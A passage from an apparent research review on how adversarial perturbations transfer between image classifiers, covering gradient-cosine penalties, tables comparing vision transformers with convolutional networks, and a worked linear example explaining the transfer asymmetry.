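Abdelnabi and Fritz also tested each part of their method separately. Accuracy on transferred perturbations was 21% when they penalised only the cosine between the networks' gradients, and 85.9% when they used only the penalties on transfer. If the losses were linear, a step along one network's gradient would not change the loss of a network whose gradient was perpendicular to it. Abdelnabi and Fritz conclude that the loss is not linear enough for perpendicular gradients to prevent transfer.

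This may be the same flaw as in one-step adversarial training. The cosine penalty applies only to gradients at the training images, so a network can satisfy it by curving its loss near each image without changing how it responds to a larger step. This would explain why accuracy on transferred perturbations reached 30% to 40% after a few epochs and then fell even though the cosine penalty was still decreasing. Networks with nearly perpendicular gradients at the original image can therefore share harmful directions over a longer distance. This strengthens the possible reply to Liu and colleagues, who measured very low cosines between the gradients of ImageNet networks at single points.

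### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers (ViTs) are the largest departure from the networks of 2014. They divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information across them, whereas a convolutional network applies small filters across the image. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) compares them with convolutional networks, both ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models (BiT). The ViT and BiT models were first trained on a much larger collection of images. The table shows the error rates of three target models on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031, for images that both source and target originally classified correctly. Each figure is the highest from three attacks.

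| Source | Target ViT-L-16 | Target BiT-50x1 | Target ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 88.9% | 43.4% | 14.0% |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| ResNet-56 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 87.2% |

Transfer was high within each group and much lower between groups. The strongest direct attacks reduced the transformers' accuracy to 0%, so the transformers were not hard to fool directly. If the networks had all learned a shared linear classifier from CIFAR-10, transfer between groups should have been higher, because they all ended their training on the same task.

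Transfer between BiT and ResNet was only 9.3% and 22.5% even though both are convolutional, so attention is not the only reason for the gap. BiT's extra training data could be responsible, but the two groups of models also differ in size and training details. Transfer between BiT and ViT was still low in one direction, although both had extra data. On ImageNet, adversarial examples transferred between two BiT models on only 25% and 28% of images. These results show that neither a broadly similar architecture nor similar pre-training guarantees high transfer, but they cannot isolate the effect of either one.

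Image size had a clearer effect. On ImageNet, perturbations from ViT-B-16 fooled the larger ViT-L-16 on 89.1% of images when both took 224 by 224 pixel images. Perturbations from that ViT-L-16 fooled a version of the same model for 512 by 512 images on only 64.5%, and the rate in the other direction was 43.4%. Resizing the perturbed images may account for some of this drop. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) similarly found that patch size influenced transfer between transformers more than model size did, so the way a network divides up its input seems to affect which perturbations fool both it and other networks.

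Most studies also found that perturbations transfer better from transformers to convolutional networks than the other way around. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) attributes this to transformers relying less on high-frequency patterns, fine detail that changes sharply from pixel to pixel. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports the same asymmetry for attacks that only query the model for its outputs, and suggests that the perturbations mostly affect local features, to which transformers are less sensitive.

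For linear models, this explanation works only if the convolutional network also has the longer gradient. Suppose the transformer's gradient has length 3 and is entirely low-frequency. The convolutional network's gradient has the same low-frequency part plus a high-frequency part of length 4, for a total length of 5. A perturbation of length 1 along the transformer's gradient changes the convolutional network's score by 3, out of a possible 5. A perturbation of the same length along the convolutional network's gradient changes the transformer's score by 1.8, out of a possible 3. Each has 60% of the effect of a direct attack, but if each score needs to change by 2, only the attack from the transformer succeeds. The asymmetry is therefore compatible with linear behaviour and doesn't show that either network is more linear.

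Transfer between transformers and convolutional networks also depends heavily on the attack. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that conventional attacks transferred only moderately from transformers to convolutional networks, and that methods designed for transformers did better. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) improved transfer by ignoring the gradient through the attention weights and perturbing only some patches at each step. Ignoring that gradient treats the attention weights as constants, which makes attention a linear operation, a fixed weighted average. The method is therefore a partial equivalent of linear backpropagation for transformers, although the paper attributes its success to less overfitting and more varied perturbations. The paper also concludes that the two types of network may use more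 similar features than expected.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained source models for all four pairings of convolutional and transformer source and target. Examples from adversarially trained sources transferred better in every pairing, and best against adversarially trained targets. The overall level of transfer depended on the architectures, but the relative advantage of adversarially trained sources was stable. The effect that Springer and colleagues found with ResNet-50s is therefore not specific to that architecture. Both results suggest that the training objective changes which directions a network shares with others, and that architecture separately affects how much they share.
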